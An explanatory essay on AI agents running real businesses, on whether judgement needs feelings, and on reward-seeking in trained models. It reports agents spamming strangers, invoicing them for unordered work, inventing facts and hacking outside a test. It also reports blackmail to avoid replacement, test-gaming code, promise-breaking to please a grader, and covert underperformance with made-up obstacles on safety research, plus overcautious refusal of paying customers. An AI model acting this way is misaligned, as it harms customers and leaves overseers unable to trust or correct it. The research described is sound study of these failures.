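In spring 2026 Andon Labs went much further and put a Claude agent called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna had $100,000, a company credit card, two human employees and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. It chose the goods, interviewed staff and found painters online, then instructed them by phone and paid them.

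Luna also made mistakes that an experienced manager would probably have avoided. It ordered too many kinds of scented candle and put too few people on the busy weekend shifts, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Forbes' *Tri godine i budžet od 100.000 dolara* adds that it tried to hire somebody in Afghanistan for a local job and got the rota wrong, so nobody came to work one day. The shop lost about $13,000 early on, and Luna estimated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. Many new shops lose money at first, so the loss alone doesn't show bad management. Luna also wasn't fully independent, because Andon Labs is the staff's legal employer and sorts out their pay when Luna cancels a shift.

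PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gives a more positive account of a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona had a budget and full authority over operations. Strong sales in the first weeks are encouraging, but they don't show that the café made a profit, and some customers probably came because an AI was in charge.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Luna and Mona each had a shop that people could walk into. Agents that start an online business have to find their own customers, and so far they have been bad at it.

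Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a 24-hour trial in which the agent ran a phone app that already had 61 users. The agent improved the code, but it spent most of the day looking for a way to reach people. The app ended the trial with 66 users and no revenue. The group then gave seven leading models $300 each, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that they earned nothing, spent about $360 and used about $2,800 of computing.

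Some models did harm. Qwen 3.8 built a service that checked software, and advertised it by email until it hit a sending limit. It bought an account with a second email provider, and when that provider blocked it too, it sent 50 strangers invoices for $12,350 of work they hadn't ordered. Bottleneck Labs ended the run and cancelled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers and sent them spam. GPT-5.6 behaved better but did little business. According to etailment, GPT-5.6 spent $58 on advertising, attracted 48 visitors and got one $19 order, which the customer never paid for.

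Andon Labs ran a larger trial with newer models, starting on 30 November 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the design. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each invented and started five businesses. Every business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, email and a browser. The rules banned unsolicited messages, including the kind of spam sent in the earlier trial. Businesses had to deliver within 24 hours, give refunds easily and sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

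| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money. Their losses ranged from $18 to $503 and totalled $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models. Fable's same-day funeral programmes lost the most, but also brought in the most money.

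Astra came first because it did so little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, refused to accept websites' terms of service, and turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule very strictly. A business that did nothing would have beaten all 15. If the purpose was to have as much money as possible after 77 hours, spending little was a sound choice for an agent that expected few sales, but it was not a sound way to build a business.

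Three days is too short to show whether any of these businesses could have made a profit, because a new firm pays for advertising before it knows what sells. Many of the ideas also depended on Christmas. No human team ran the same trial for comparison.

All 12 sales in the trial came through Google advertisements. Of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements, 1.7% bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Fable made 11 sales, which at 1.7% means about 650 clicks. At 4%, those clicks would have produced about 26 sales, and chance alone would rarely reduce 26 to 11. So Fable probably did sell worse than usual, although a three-day-old website might do so whoever runs it.

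Fable spent about $1,710 to earn its $698. If it had made 26 sales of the same average size, and the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfil, it would have lost only about $14 per business. That fits Andon Labs' conclusion that the best models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close.

### Software projects

Agents have managed far bigger projects in software. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Claude translated about 535,000 lines in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than anyone could read carefully, so the engineer can't have approved each decision separately.

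Translating a program suits agents because the new program should do the same things as the old one, and a computer can run both and compare them. Nobody has to decide what the program is for or whether anyone will want it, whereas the agents given $1,000 and an empty website had to start with those decisions.

Scores fall when the test involves more judgement. FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, tests whether a project's maintainer would accept an agent's change. Maintainers may reject a change that works, for example because it will be hard to maintain. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November 2026, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

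### What goes wrong, and what has improved

Lost memory used to be among the most obvious problems. The journalist Evan Ratliff staffed his startup, HurumoAI, almost entirely with agents. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the agents gave the one human intern tasks and then forgot about the tasks. One agent fired her by voicemail and later messaged her as if she still worked there. The leading models on Vending-Bench 2 now keep going for a simulated year, so this problem has shrunk a lot, at least when the harness provides good notes and reminders.

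However, remembering an event is easier than learning from it. On day 163 of one AutoVend run, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send out 16 units of a product when the warehouse had three. It got an error and corrected the order. Five days later it repeated the same four impossible requests.

AI systems also have less trouble using tools than they did. In one of the 2025 vending runs, o3-mini began typing the names of its tools as text instead of calling them, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the run ended. GPT-6.1 Sol made nearly 4,000 tool calls in an average AutoVend run and earned more than any other model. Many of the remaining obstacles come from outside the systems themselves. LinkedIn banned HurumoAI's agents because it doesn't allow bots, and Astra asked for human help 21 times in a trial that didn't allow any.

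It is harder to tell whether agents still give in to pressure as easily as Claudius did. In Vending-Bench 2, the best models make good profits even though some suppliers try to cheat them. But a simulated supplier is probably easier to resist than an office full of people who enjoy testing what the agent will agree to.

Invented facts remain common. HurumoAI's technology chief, an agent called Ash, reported that the app's performance on phones had improved by 40%, though nobody had worked on it. Ratliff estimated that a tenth of what the agents told him was made up. The agents also stored these inventions in memory and later recalled them as true, so a better memory can make the problem worse. Luna told NBC News that it had ordered goods the shop didn't have. In the December trial, Gemini 4 Neon promised customers things it couldn't yet supply and twice entered a false date of birth on a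 form. Fable refused to enter one, calling it "a false statement about identity", so the problem now varies a good deal between models.

Agents seem to have improved least at setting priorities. HurumoAI's agents took a joke about a company trip seriously and exchanged more than 150 messages about venues and dates before Ratliff shut them down. The AutoVend agents made similar errors. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted 0.16% of its stock, less than any other model, but its machines were completely empty a quarter of the time. Kimi K3 kept reordering the same 21 products, and ordered 80 more units of one when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse. DeepSeek paid 35 yuan to visit a machine that had earned 5 yuan since the last visit, and added four items.

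GPT-6.1 Sol, by contrast, set its prices much worse than the other models, by Shi and colleagues' measure. It still made by far the most money, probably because it kept its machines full of things people wanted to buy.

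## Does sound judgement need feelings?

An agent that pays 35 yuan to visit a vending machine that has earned 5 yuan is making a poor choice, even though it has all the numbers it needs. Neurologists have met people with a similar problem, who reason well about a decision and then decide badly. The best known is a patient whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio called Elliot. Elliot's case is a large part of why some people think a decision-maker without feelings will lack judgement, however intelligent it is.

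### Elliot

Elliot lost the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets, on both sides to a brain tumour, along with some related areas. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) report in *The somatic marker hypothesis* that he could then no longer plan ahead and chose unsuitable friends, business partners and activities. Yet he did as well as other people, or better, on tests of memory, attention, estimation and even knowledge of social rules.

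Elliot and other patients with this injury also had difficulty expressing emotion and experiencing feelings, and their bodies reacted abnormally to emotional material but not to neutral material. Damasio concluded that this emotional change had caused the bad decisions.

Sutskever told Patel about a man, probably the same one, though he remembered the cause as a stroke or an accident. He said the man felt no emotion and could still solve little puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions.

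Damasio set out his explanation, the somatic (bodily) marker hypothesis, in the 1994 book *Descartes' Error*. When someone considers an option, the body reacts, or the brain simulates that reaction, and this marks the option as attractive or alarming. The person then thinks carefully about only the promising options. The manager with the damp ceiling could respond in hundreds of ways, including selling the building, but she doesn't have to weigh most of them. Without markers, she might deliberate endlessly or pick something other people would have dismissed at once.

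### Four decks of cards

Elliot passed the ordinary tests, so Antoine Bechara, Damasio and others at the University of Iowa designed one more like the decisions he got wrong. In the Iowa gambling task, a player gets $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins money, but some also carry a penalty. The player doesn't know how the decks differ or when the game will end. The first ten cards of each deck work out as follows, based on the card-by-card list in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*.

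| Deck | Win on every card | Penalties in the first ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

At these rates, a player who takes all 100 cards from A and B loses $2,500, and one who sticks to C and D wins $2,500.

In the first study, from 1994, 44 healthy people gradually moved to the good decks, while six patients with damage that included the ventromedial area kept preferring the bad ones. Elliot took the test several times and never learned to avoid the bad decks. Two years later the Iowa group measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, in seven patients and 12 healthy players. Everyone reacted after winning or losing. The healthy players also began to react before taking a card, more strongly when it came from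 a bad deck, but the patients did not.

In the most famous version, published in 1997, Bechara and his colleagues stopped ten healthy players and six patients after 20 cards, and then every ten cards, to ask what they knew about the game. They reported that the healthy players began to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat when about to choose from them, before they could say which decks were bad. About 30% of the healthy players never fully worked out the game but still played normally, while half of the patients worked it out and kept choosing badly.

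If that is right, feelings guided the healthy players before knowledge did, and knowledge alone was not enough for the patients. A language model that can explain a risk perfectly and then ignore it would seem to have the same problem as the patients.

### What the players knew

The Iowa group had asked very open questions, such as "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game." Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that players knew more than such questions revealed. They asked 20 students to rate each deck, to estimate its wins, its losses and how often the losses came, and to say which deck they would choose if they could keep only one.

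Each time they were interrupted, including the first, most of these students knew to rate one of the two good decks as the best. They knew this more reliably than they acted on it. Those who chose well could nearly always give figures that justified the choice. Another 20 students answered the original open questions and played about equally well, so the detailed questions had probably not taught anyone the game. Maia and McClelland claim to have shown that the players' behaviour can be explained without unconscious feelings, not that such feelings were absent. They also point out that the 1997 evidence for good choices before any hunch was not statistically significant.

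The players may instead have sweated because the gamble was large, not because it was unwise. In the original game, the bad decks also have the largest wins and losses. When other researchers rearranged the decks so that the good ones had the largest wins and losses, players sweated more before choosing from those.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that their theory's main claim is that emotional signals help reasoning, whether or not people are aware of them. They added that knowledge alone can't explain why some people know the right choice but don't make it. The reply is reasonable, but Dunn and colleagues think it gives up much of what made the theory distinctive.

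Later measurements went against the theory. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, recorded skin conductance and tested players' knowledge in the same experiment. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* reports that the players did well, but their skin conductance before a choice did not differ between the decks at any stage. Its own tests, on a game in which the odds changed, also failed to support the hypothesis, though the paper warns that the experiment may be at fault when a prediction fails.

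Dunn and colleagues looked for patients who had lost the bodily signals. Six people with pure autonomic failure, a disease that stops the nervous system from producing reactions such as sweating, chose better than healthy players. People with spinal cord injuries at the neck chose about as well as healthy players. Defenders of the theory can say that other signals still reached the brain, or that the brain simulated the missing ones. Nobody can block both the simulation and every signal from the body, so the theory is very hard to disprove. About a fifth of healthy adults also do badly at the game, and presumably most of them manage their lives well enough.

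### What the injury took away

Elliot's injury did not simply remove his feelings. The patients in the 1996 study still reacted when they won or lost money, but they did not react beforehand. Dunn and colleagues also describe a patient known as RMB, who had damage to part of the same region and played badly, although RMB's emotional responses seemed largely normal.

Maia and McClelland instead favour the explanation that such patients struggle to abandon a habit that has stopped paying. The early cards are misleading: a player who takes the first eight from deck B is $800 up, compared with $250 for deck C, but the ninth card in deck B loses $1,250. To play well, people have to reverse a preference that their early winnings justified. In simpler experiments, patients with this kind of damage learned which of two patterns was rewarded, but had trouble when the experimenters switched the reward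 to the other pattern. Some kept choosing the old pattern even though they could say that the rule had changed.

Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this by rearranging the cards within each deck so that the bad decks no longer looked good at first. They changed nothing else about the game. The patients then played about as well as healthy people. If the patients had lost a general emotional sense of which options were bad, the new order shouldn't have helped them so much.

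Elliot's case is therefore good evidence that a person can have excellent test scores and poor judgement, and the same could be true of a machine. It is much weaker evidence that a lack of feeling caused his poor judgement.

### Language models at the card table

Language models' results on the Iowa game suggest that playing it well doesn't require feelings. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the game to 120 people and to GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, changing the wording and payoffs so that the models couldn't rely on having read about the original. All five models chose the good decks more often than people did, and all except GPT-4o came close to two standard strategies that take only a few lines of code. One of these, ε-greedy, has nothing resembling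 a feeling. It usually picks whatever has paid best so far and occasionally tries something at random.

When Li and colleagues fitted a psychological model to the choices, four of the five systems reacted to penalties more strongly than people did. A system's choices can therefore show a strong aversion to losses even though no one has established that the system feels them. The fit doesn't measure whether a loss felt bad.

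The researchers also used a card-sorting test in which players have to discover an unstated rule and notice when it changes. Most of the models did better than people on this test, which requires an ability close to the one Maia and McClelland think the patients had lost.

The models looked less sensible in a third game, where a coin was hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. Players could see how many boxes were each colour, and bet on the colour of the one with the coin. The models nearly always picked the more common colour, but most hardly varied how much they bet. O4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked around 90% whether the split was six to four or nine to one, while people staked about 25% at six to four and raised their bets as the odds improved.

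Large bets won the most points in the game, but they would be disastrous with savings that had to last. Someone who starts with £100, bets 90% of what they have each time at even odds, and wins six rounds out of ten ends up with about 47p. Betting 25% each time would leave them with £121. Fear might produce the caution that is valuable here, but a formula can supply it too. At even odds, money grows fastest when the share bet each time is 2p − 1, where p is the chance of winning, so the best share for a 60% chance is 20%.

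The models tested date from 2024 and 2025 and played short games with clear payoffs, so the results don't measure how well today's systems set priorities in a business. They do show that a system can do very well on the task once used as evidence that sound judgement needs feelings, without any of the bodily reactions Damasio had in mind.

One small experiment seems to support Damasio. In *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, Glover (2026) tested Gemma 3 1B, a model far smaller than the ones companies use as agents. The model had to choose between a blue path, where earlier travellers had been hurt, and a red path, where they had been safe. Its strong bias towards blue made this hard. In some runs, the prompt described what had happened to the travellers. In others, Glover added a pattern to the model's internal activity as a stand-in for an emotional memory. The pattern had been recorded while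 the model was processing text about the experience.

| What the model had | Good choices |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| The emotional pattern only | 22% |
| The description only | 52% |
| Both | 80% |

The pattern didn't help on its own, but it made the description much more effective, roughly as Damasio's theory would suggest. But each figure comes from only 40 answers, and at the strength needed, about half of the model's responses went off topic. The study also didn't compare the pattern with one recorded from something unemotional, so any strong push away from the model's habit might have helped it act on what it had read. A larger model may follow the description without needing the pattern.

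### A feeling as an early score

Sutskever suggests that evolution built emotions into people's value function, their running sense of how well things are going. His account doesn't depend on physical reactions such as sweating palms.

His example of the lost chess piece can be put into numbers. Suppose a player has a 60% chance of winning, carelessly loses a rook, and now has a 20% chance. If V is the value function, the signal from that move is

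V(after) − V(before) = 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40

The player can learn from the mistake at once. Without V, the only signal is the result of the game, perhaps 40 moves later, and it applies equally to every move, good or bad. A player who blundered but still won would get a reward for the blunder. The sinking feeling after losing a piece does the same job as the −0.40. But chess programs have long calculated such estimates, and few people think the programs mind losing.

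A value function is harder to learn for open-ended work. Patel objected that a program can look hopeless until its author replaces a bad idea with a good one, so a score given partway through may mean little. Sutskever thought that learning a value function for such work would be difficult, but that neural networks could do it.

He also thinks it helps that emotions are crude. Simple signals are useful in a wide range of situations, so feelings that evolved mostly in our mammal ancestors still serve people fairly well in modern life. They also go wrong, as when hunger, if it counts as an emotion, leads people to overeat where food is plentiful. A business agent may face a similar choice between a detailed estimate that works in familiar markets and a rough one that also works in unfamiliar ones.

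Sutskever concedes that a model can learn without a value function, only more slowly, so he isn't saying that a machine must have emotions. For a model that can practise on millions of problems, slower learning mostly means spending more on computing. It matters more for an agent that has one shop and one year, because the shop may fail before the final result arrives.

### Emotion concepts inside Claude

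Language models turn out to have internal patterns that do some of the work of emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for them in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" to "desperate", and had the model write 12 short stories about a character with each emotion on each of 100 topics. They then fed the 205,200 stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity as long lists of numbers. For each emotion, they calculated

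emotion vector = average activity for that emotion − average activity for all the emotions

and removed patterns that also appeared in unemotional conversations. The result is a direction in the model's internal activity that represents, say, fear. Researchers can measure how active it is, or "steer" the model by adding more of it while the model is running.

These vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user mentions taking the painkiller Tylenol, and only the dose varies. As it rises to a lethal level, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less. In another version, the user cheerfully says the pain has gone and asks for more, and the "terrified" vector is nevertheless more active at dangerous doses.

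The researchers tested whether the vectors affect choices by asking the model to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64. They converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. The model's preference for an activity tended to rise with how strongly the activity activated the "blissful" vector and fall with how strongly it activated "hostile".

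That could have been a coincidence of meaning, so they steered the model while it read half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the chance of choosing an option that is d points ahead is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so the model would choose an activity over an otherwise equally attractive one about 77% of the time with "blissful" added, and about 15% of the time with "hostile" added.

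The effects go beyond stated preferences. Anthropic's research summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a test in which the model gets programming tasks that it can't complete honestly. One task is to write a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than is possible. The model's first attempt is correct but too slow. It then finds a mathematical property that the test cases share, and writes a shortcut that passes them but wouldn't work on other lists. "Desperate" becomes more active with each failure, peaks as the model considers cheating, and subsides once the tests pass. Adding "desperate" made the model cheat more often (14 times as often, according to Glover), and adding "calm" made it cheat less.

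An unreleased early version of Sonnet 4.5 also took part in a fictional scenario where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, which it did 22% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering the model toward desperation raised this rate to 72%, while steering it toward calm lowered it to 0%. Steering it away from nervousness also made blackmail more common, as though the model had lost some useful hesitation.

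Someone who read only the model's reasoning could miss this. With "calm" reduced, the model wrote in capitals and openly discussed whether to cheat. With "desperate" added, it cheated just as much, but its reasoning sometimes looked composed and methodical.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns functional emotions, because they affect the model's behaviour much as emotions affect a person's. The experiments do not show that Claude feels anything. A model that has learned from human writing how desperate people behave could behave the same way whether or not it feels anything. The vectors also track whichever emotion matters to the current passage, including a fictional character's, rather than a lasting mood.

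### Emotions, words or situations

The arrangement of the vectors is probably not special to Claude. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the first part of the study with newly generated stories on a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that was not trained as an assistant. The main dimension again ran from unpleasant to pleasant, and its correlation with people's ratings of the same emotions was 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude. A second dimension, for intensity, was less stable, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated. The paper did not test steering, the part of the original study that matters most for decisions.

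Much of the pattern was already present in Gemma's representations of single words, before the model had processed any context. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that averaging fixed word representations is enough to tell which emotion a story is about, even when the story never names it. A story about a man who is facing arrest and has lost his job and his wife contains many words that often appear near "desperate". This result weakens the evidence from the stories, as Sofroniew and colleagues had partly anticipated, but word averages can't explain the effects of changing the Tylenol dose or of steering.

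Goldenberg and Gross, who study human emotion, accept that steering changes what the model writes but don't think this amounts to emotion. Fear narrows a person's attention and speeds up some decisions, and these effects last for a while. They argue that Claude's vectors shift the output as any other context would, and that the model does the same fixed computation for every word. They don't rule out emotions in machines and wouldn't require a body or even conscious feeling, but they would require a lasting change in how the system processes information.

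There is some evidence of such a change in a later model. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, negative emotion vectors made the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions, while positive ones had the opposite effect (discussed in Peiris, 2026, *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*). An emotion-like signal can therefore at least alter how long a reasoning model thinks.

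But Peiris doubts that emotion is the right description. A vector for the personality trait "perfectionist" had the same effect as one for paranoia, which suggests to her that both made the model treat the situation as risky. On this view, the model represents situations, such as having few options left, and the emotion vectors pick up only the part that people usually describe in emotional terms. She proposes checking the emotion vectors in episodes where Mythos Preview concealed what it was doing. If they stay flat while other signs of concealment are active, a developer who monitors only the "desperate" vector will miss some of the most dangerous behaviour.

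Whatever they represent, the vectors make a poor value function. In one episode, Mythos Preview failed to prove something that can't be proved, settled on a trivial trick, and presented an incorrect proof while the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors became more active. In the programming tests, the "desperate" vector subsided when the cheat passed. A good engineer would still be uneasy, because the code doesn't work. The vectors seem to track whether the model has found a way to finish, even if that way doesn't solve the problem.

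### Four jobs for a feeling

Feelings may help people make decisions in at least four ways. They can draw people's attention to what matters, shorten deliberation, give them a stake in the result, and make them care about others. A machine may need feelings for some of these but not others.

It seems possible for a system to mark what matters without feeling anything. A person who reads that a wall socket has gone brown may feel alarmed before thinking about the refund. A model that reacts to a lethal dose mentioned in a cheerful message has a signal that could serve the same purpose. The agent in the kettle example might have such a signal and still close the case, if nothing in its training or harness makes it act on the signal. That would be a fault in how the system uses the signal, and adding a feeling of fear wouldn't obviously fix it.

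An agent also doesn't need to feel bored or fed up to stop thinking. It can stop when the likely benefit of another step no longer justifies the time and trouble. For the agents that kept writing about the £350 train ticket, one more email with a 0.2% chance of success was worth 70p at most, before counting the annoyance to whoever had to read it. Estimating the 0.2% is the hard part, because it takes judgement about the particular case. People often have a rough sense of such odds without being able to explain it. If Damasio is right that feelings supply this sense, a machine needs a substitute that is equally fast and broad, and a learned value function is the obvious candidate.

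According to the argument about stakes, people take care because they will suffer if things go wrong. A shopkeeper who sells metal cubes below cost can't pay the rent, whereas Claudius lost nothing that it could feel. But a personal stake can also spoil a decision. Courts don't let judges hear cases about their own money, and surgeons usually avoid operating on their own children. In the blackmail scenario, the model had something like a stake, since it was about to be replaced, and its behaviour got worse. An owner needs the agent to give the right weight to the owner's losses. Developers can try to train this using scores, but the agent may learn to pursue the score instead.

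The case for needing feelings is strongest in moral decisions. Someone who has been in pain knows why it is bad, and people naturally hesitate to let a machine that may never have felt anything decide which patient gets the last hospital bed. But if the purpose is to relieve suffering, the sound choice is the one expected to relieve the most, whoever or whatever makes it. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone can still treat one well by believing what patients say about it, and a model has read far more such testimony than any doctor. The model may do worse with harms that people have seldom described, where a human could imagine being in the patient's place.

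Claude's very low ranking of fraud against the elderly shows that it has learned what people object to. "Angry" also became active when a user asked for help getting young, low-income, high-spending customers to use a product more. But steering moved the model's preferences by hundreds of points, and desperation made it more likely to cheat and blackmail. People's consciences also fail under pressure, which is one reason hospitals don't rely on conscience alone. Asking whether an agent feels sorry for patients would not establish how it treats them when it is failing at its task and running out of time, and a hospital would need to know that before letting the agent allocate beds.

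## Do they pursue the purpose they were given?

An agent that predicts well and acts efficiently can still decide badly if it is working towards the wrong goal. Suppose the kettle shop trains its refund agent to pay out as little as possible. A weak agent might find a pretext to refuse 50 of 1,000 honest claims, while a more capable one that reads the small print more closely might find one for 400. The more capable agent gets the better score, but if each honest customer refused costs the shop £100 in lost business, it does £40,000 of damage instead of £5,000.

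Better models misread fewer requests, so they less often serve the wrong purpose by accident. But a model can also understand what its owner wants and do something else. Researchers call the match between a system's aims and those of the people it works for "alignment". Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment".

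An AI system can become more capable without keeping more closely to the purpose it was given. OpenAI described GPT-5.6 as a meaningful step up in computer security skills, but also found it more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a secure test and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which weaker agents with the same aim would probably have failed to do.

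### Learning to please the scorer

Suppose a developer trains the refund agent on 100 practice complaints, and a program scores how it handles each one. For 95 of them, the program awards a point for doing what the shop would want. The other five mention a danger, such as a scorched socket, and for these the program only checks whether the agent's closing note contains the words "safety team informed". An agent that serves the shop warns the safety team but words its note differently, so it scores 95. If an agent has worked out what the program checks, it writes those words without warning the team and scores 100.

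Reinforcement learning makes whatever scores well more common. In a simplified version, each round of training changes the share of attempts that use an approach like this:

new share = old share × (score of that approach / average score)

If the agent starts by aiming at the program in 10% of its attempts, the average score is 95.5, and one round raises that share to about 10.5%. After 86 rounds, the share passes 90%. The 95 ordinary complaints don't prevent this, because both approaches get full marks on them.

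The Price equation, which biologists use to study natural selection, is a more general version of this sum. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to language models. In a simulation where reward depended on the quality of an action, traits that tended to accompany quality also became more common, even though they were not themselves rewarded.

Something similar happens in real models. Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal activity, gave models maths puzzles and a file with the answers, and told them not to open it. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that ordinary training, which rewarded correct answers, taught the models to open the file almost every time. Goodfire says it can sharply reduce such cheating by using signals from inside the model to reward the right method as well as the right answer. It has tried this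 only on models about 1/300 the size of the leading ones.

### Setting the grader against the user

Someone who watched the refund agent handle only the 95 ordinary complaints couldn't tell which approach it was using. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) present a way to tell the two approaches apart. They call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, meaning whatever process scores its work. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training, and changed what those versions believed.

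The researchers made two copies of each version. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks, according to which the grader preferred, say, single quotation marks in computer code while users preferred double ones. The second copy learned the reverse. The documents had to mention both parties, because a helpful model that knew only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it. The measure was

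gap = share of single quotes when the grader prefers them − share of single quotes when users prefer them

A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and a positive gap means that the model sided with the grader. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap grew from the early versions to the late ones. It changed much less when the opposing parties in the documents were users and OpenAI's leadership, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to everyone. The increase was clear on some tests and doubtful on others.

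The researchers also tested honesty, which matters more than harmless quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the job. One copy believed that the grader rewarded finishing the job and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other believed the opposite. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports how often each copy broke its promise.

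| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the job | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In one run, the late version recalled that the leadership treated broken commitments as a serious failure. It then reasoned that an honest answer would fail the grader's tests, and broke its promise. It had already identified what its developers wanted, so understanding their wishes better would not have helped.

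The late version was also more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would earn the reward. If the models recognised that they were being tested for honesty, a company comparing them could easily have trusted the late version by mistake.

These results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and OpenAI did not release these versions to the public. The researchers examined several other explanations for the change, including that later versions had absorbed the invented documents better, and found that none accounted for it.

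### Varied practice

Amodei hopes that more varied training will make models better at unfamiliar work. However, *Physics of RL* proposes, based on a deliberately simplified mathematical model, that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 practice attempts. If they all concern one shop, the agent can memorize that shop's policy. Spread over 1,000 businesses, they allow only ten attempts each, too few to master any one policy, but working out what the scorer will check helps in all 10,000. In the toy model, enough variety let reward-seeking take over even when it was very rare at the start. Each time its starting frequency was cut tenfold, the variety needed grew by a roughly constant factor.

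But finding out what the owner wants is also a strategy that works everywhere. Which of the two strategies spreads presumably depends on how often scorers reward something that owners don't want. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI's researchers added to a model's training a small share of realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests of deception, cheating and other behaviour. Training on health questions alone also improved its behaviour in other fields.

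### Doing less without saying so

An agent can also fail its owner by secretly underperforming. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported that staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoning solutions that worked, or reporting obstacles that didn't exist, when it did safety research. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* reports that one project made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

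OpenAI tested this with pairs of coding tasks that had the same technical content. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one looked like research into making AI safer and the other like research into making it more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the task looked like safety research and 16% when it looked like capability research. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference. The researchers then removed certain attempts, one group after another, to find the source of Astra's gap.

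| Attempts still included | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| No open refusals | 5 |
| Also no stated decisions to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also no sign of ethical doubt in the reasoning | 0.75 |

Most of the gap therefore came from attempts where the model expressed some ethical doubt but neither refused nor wrote that it would do less. The doubts may not have caused the drop, since the tasks that raised them may have differed in other ways. But telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits OpenAI's simplest explanation, that Astra is overcautious. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research, though it can't rule out motives that never appeared in the written reasoning.

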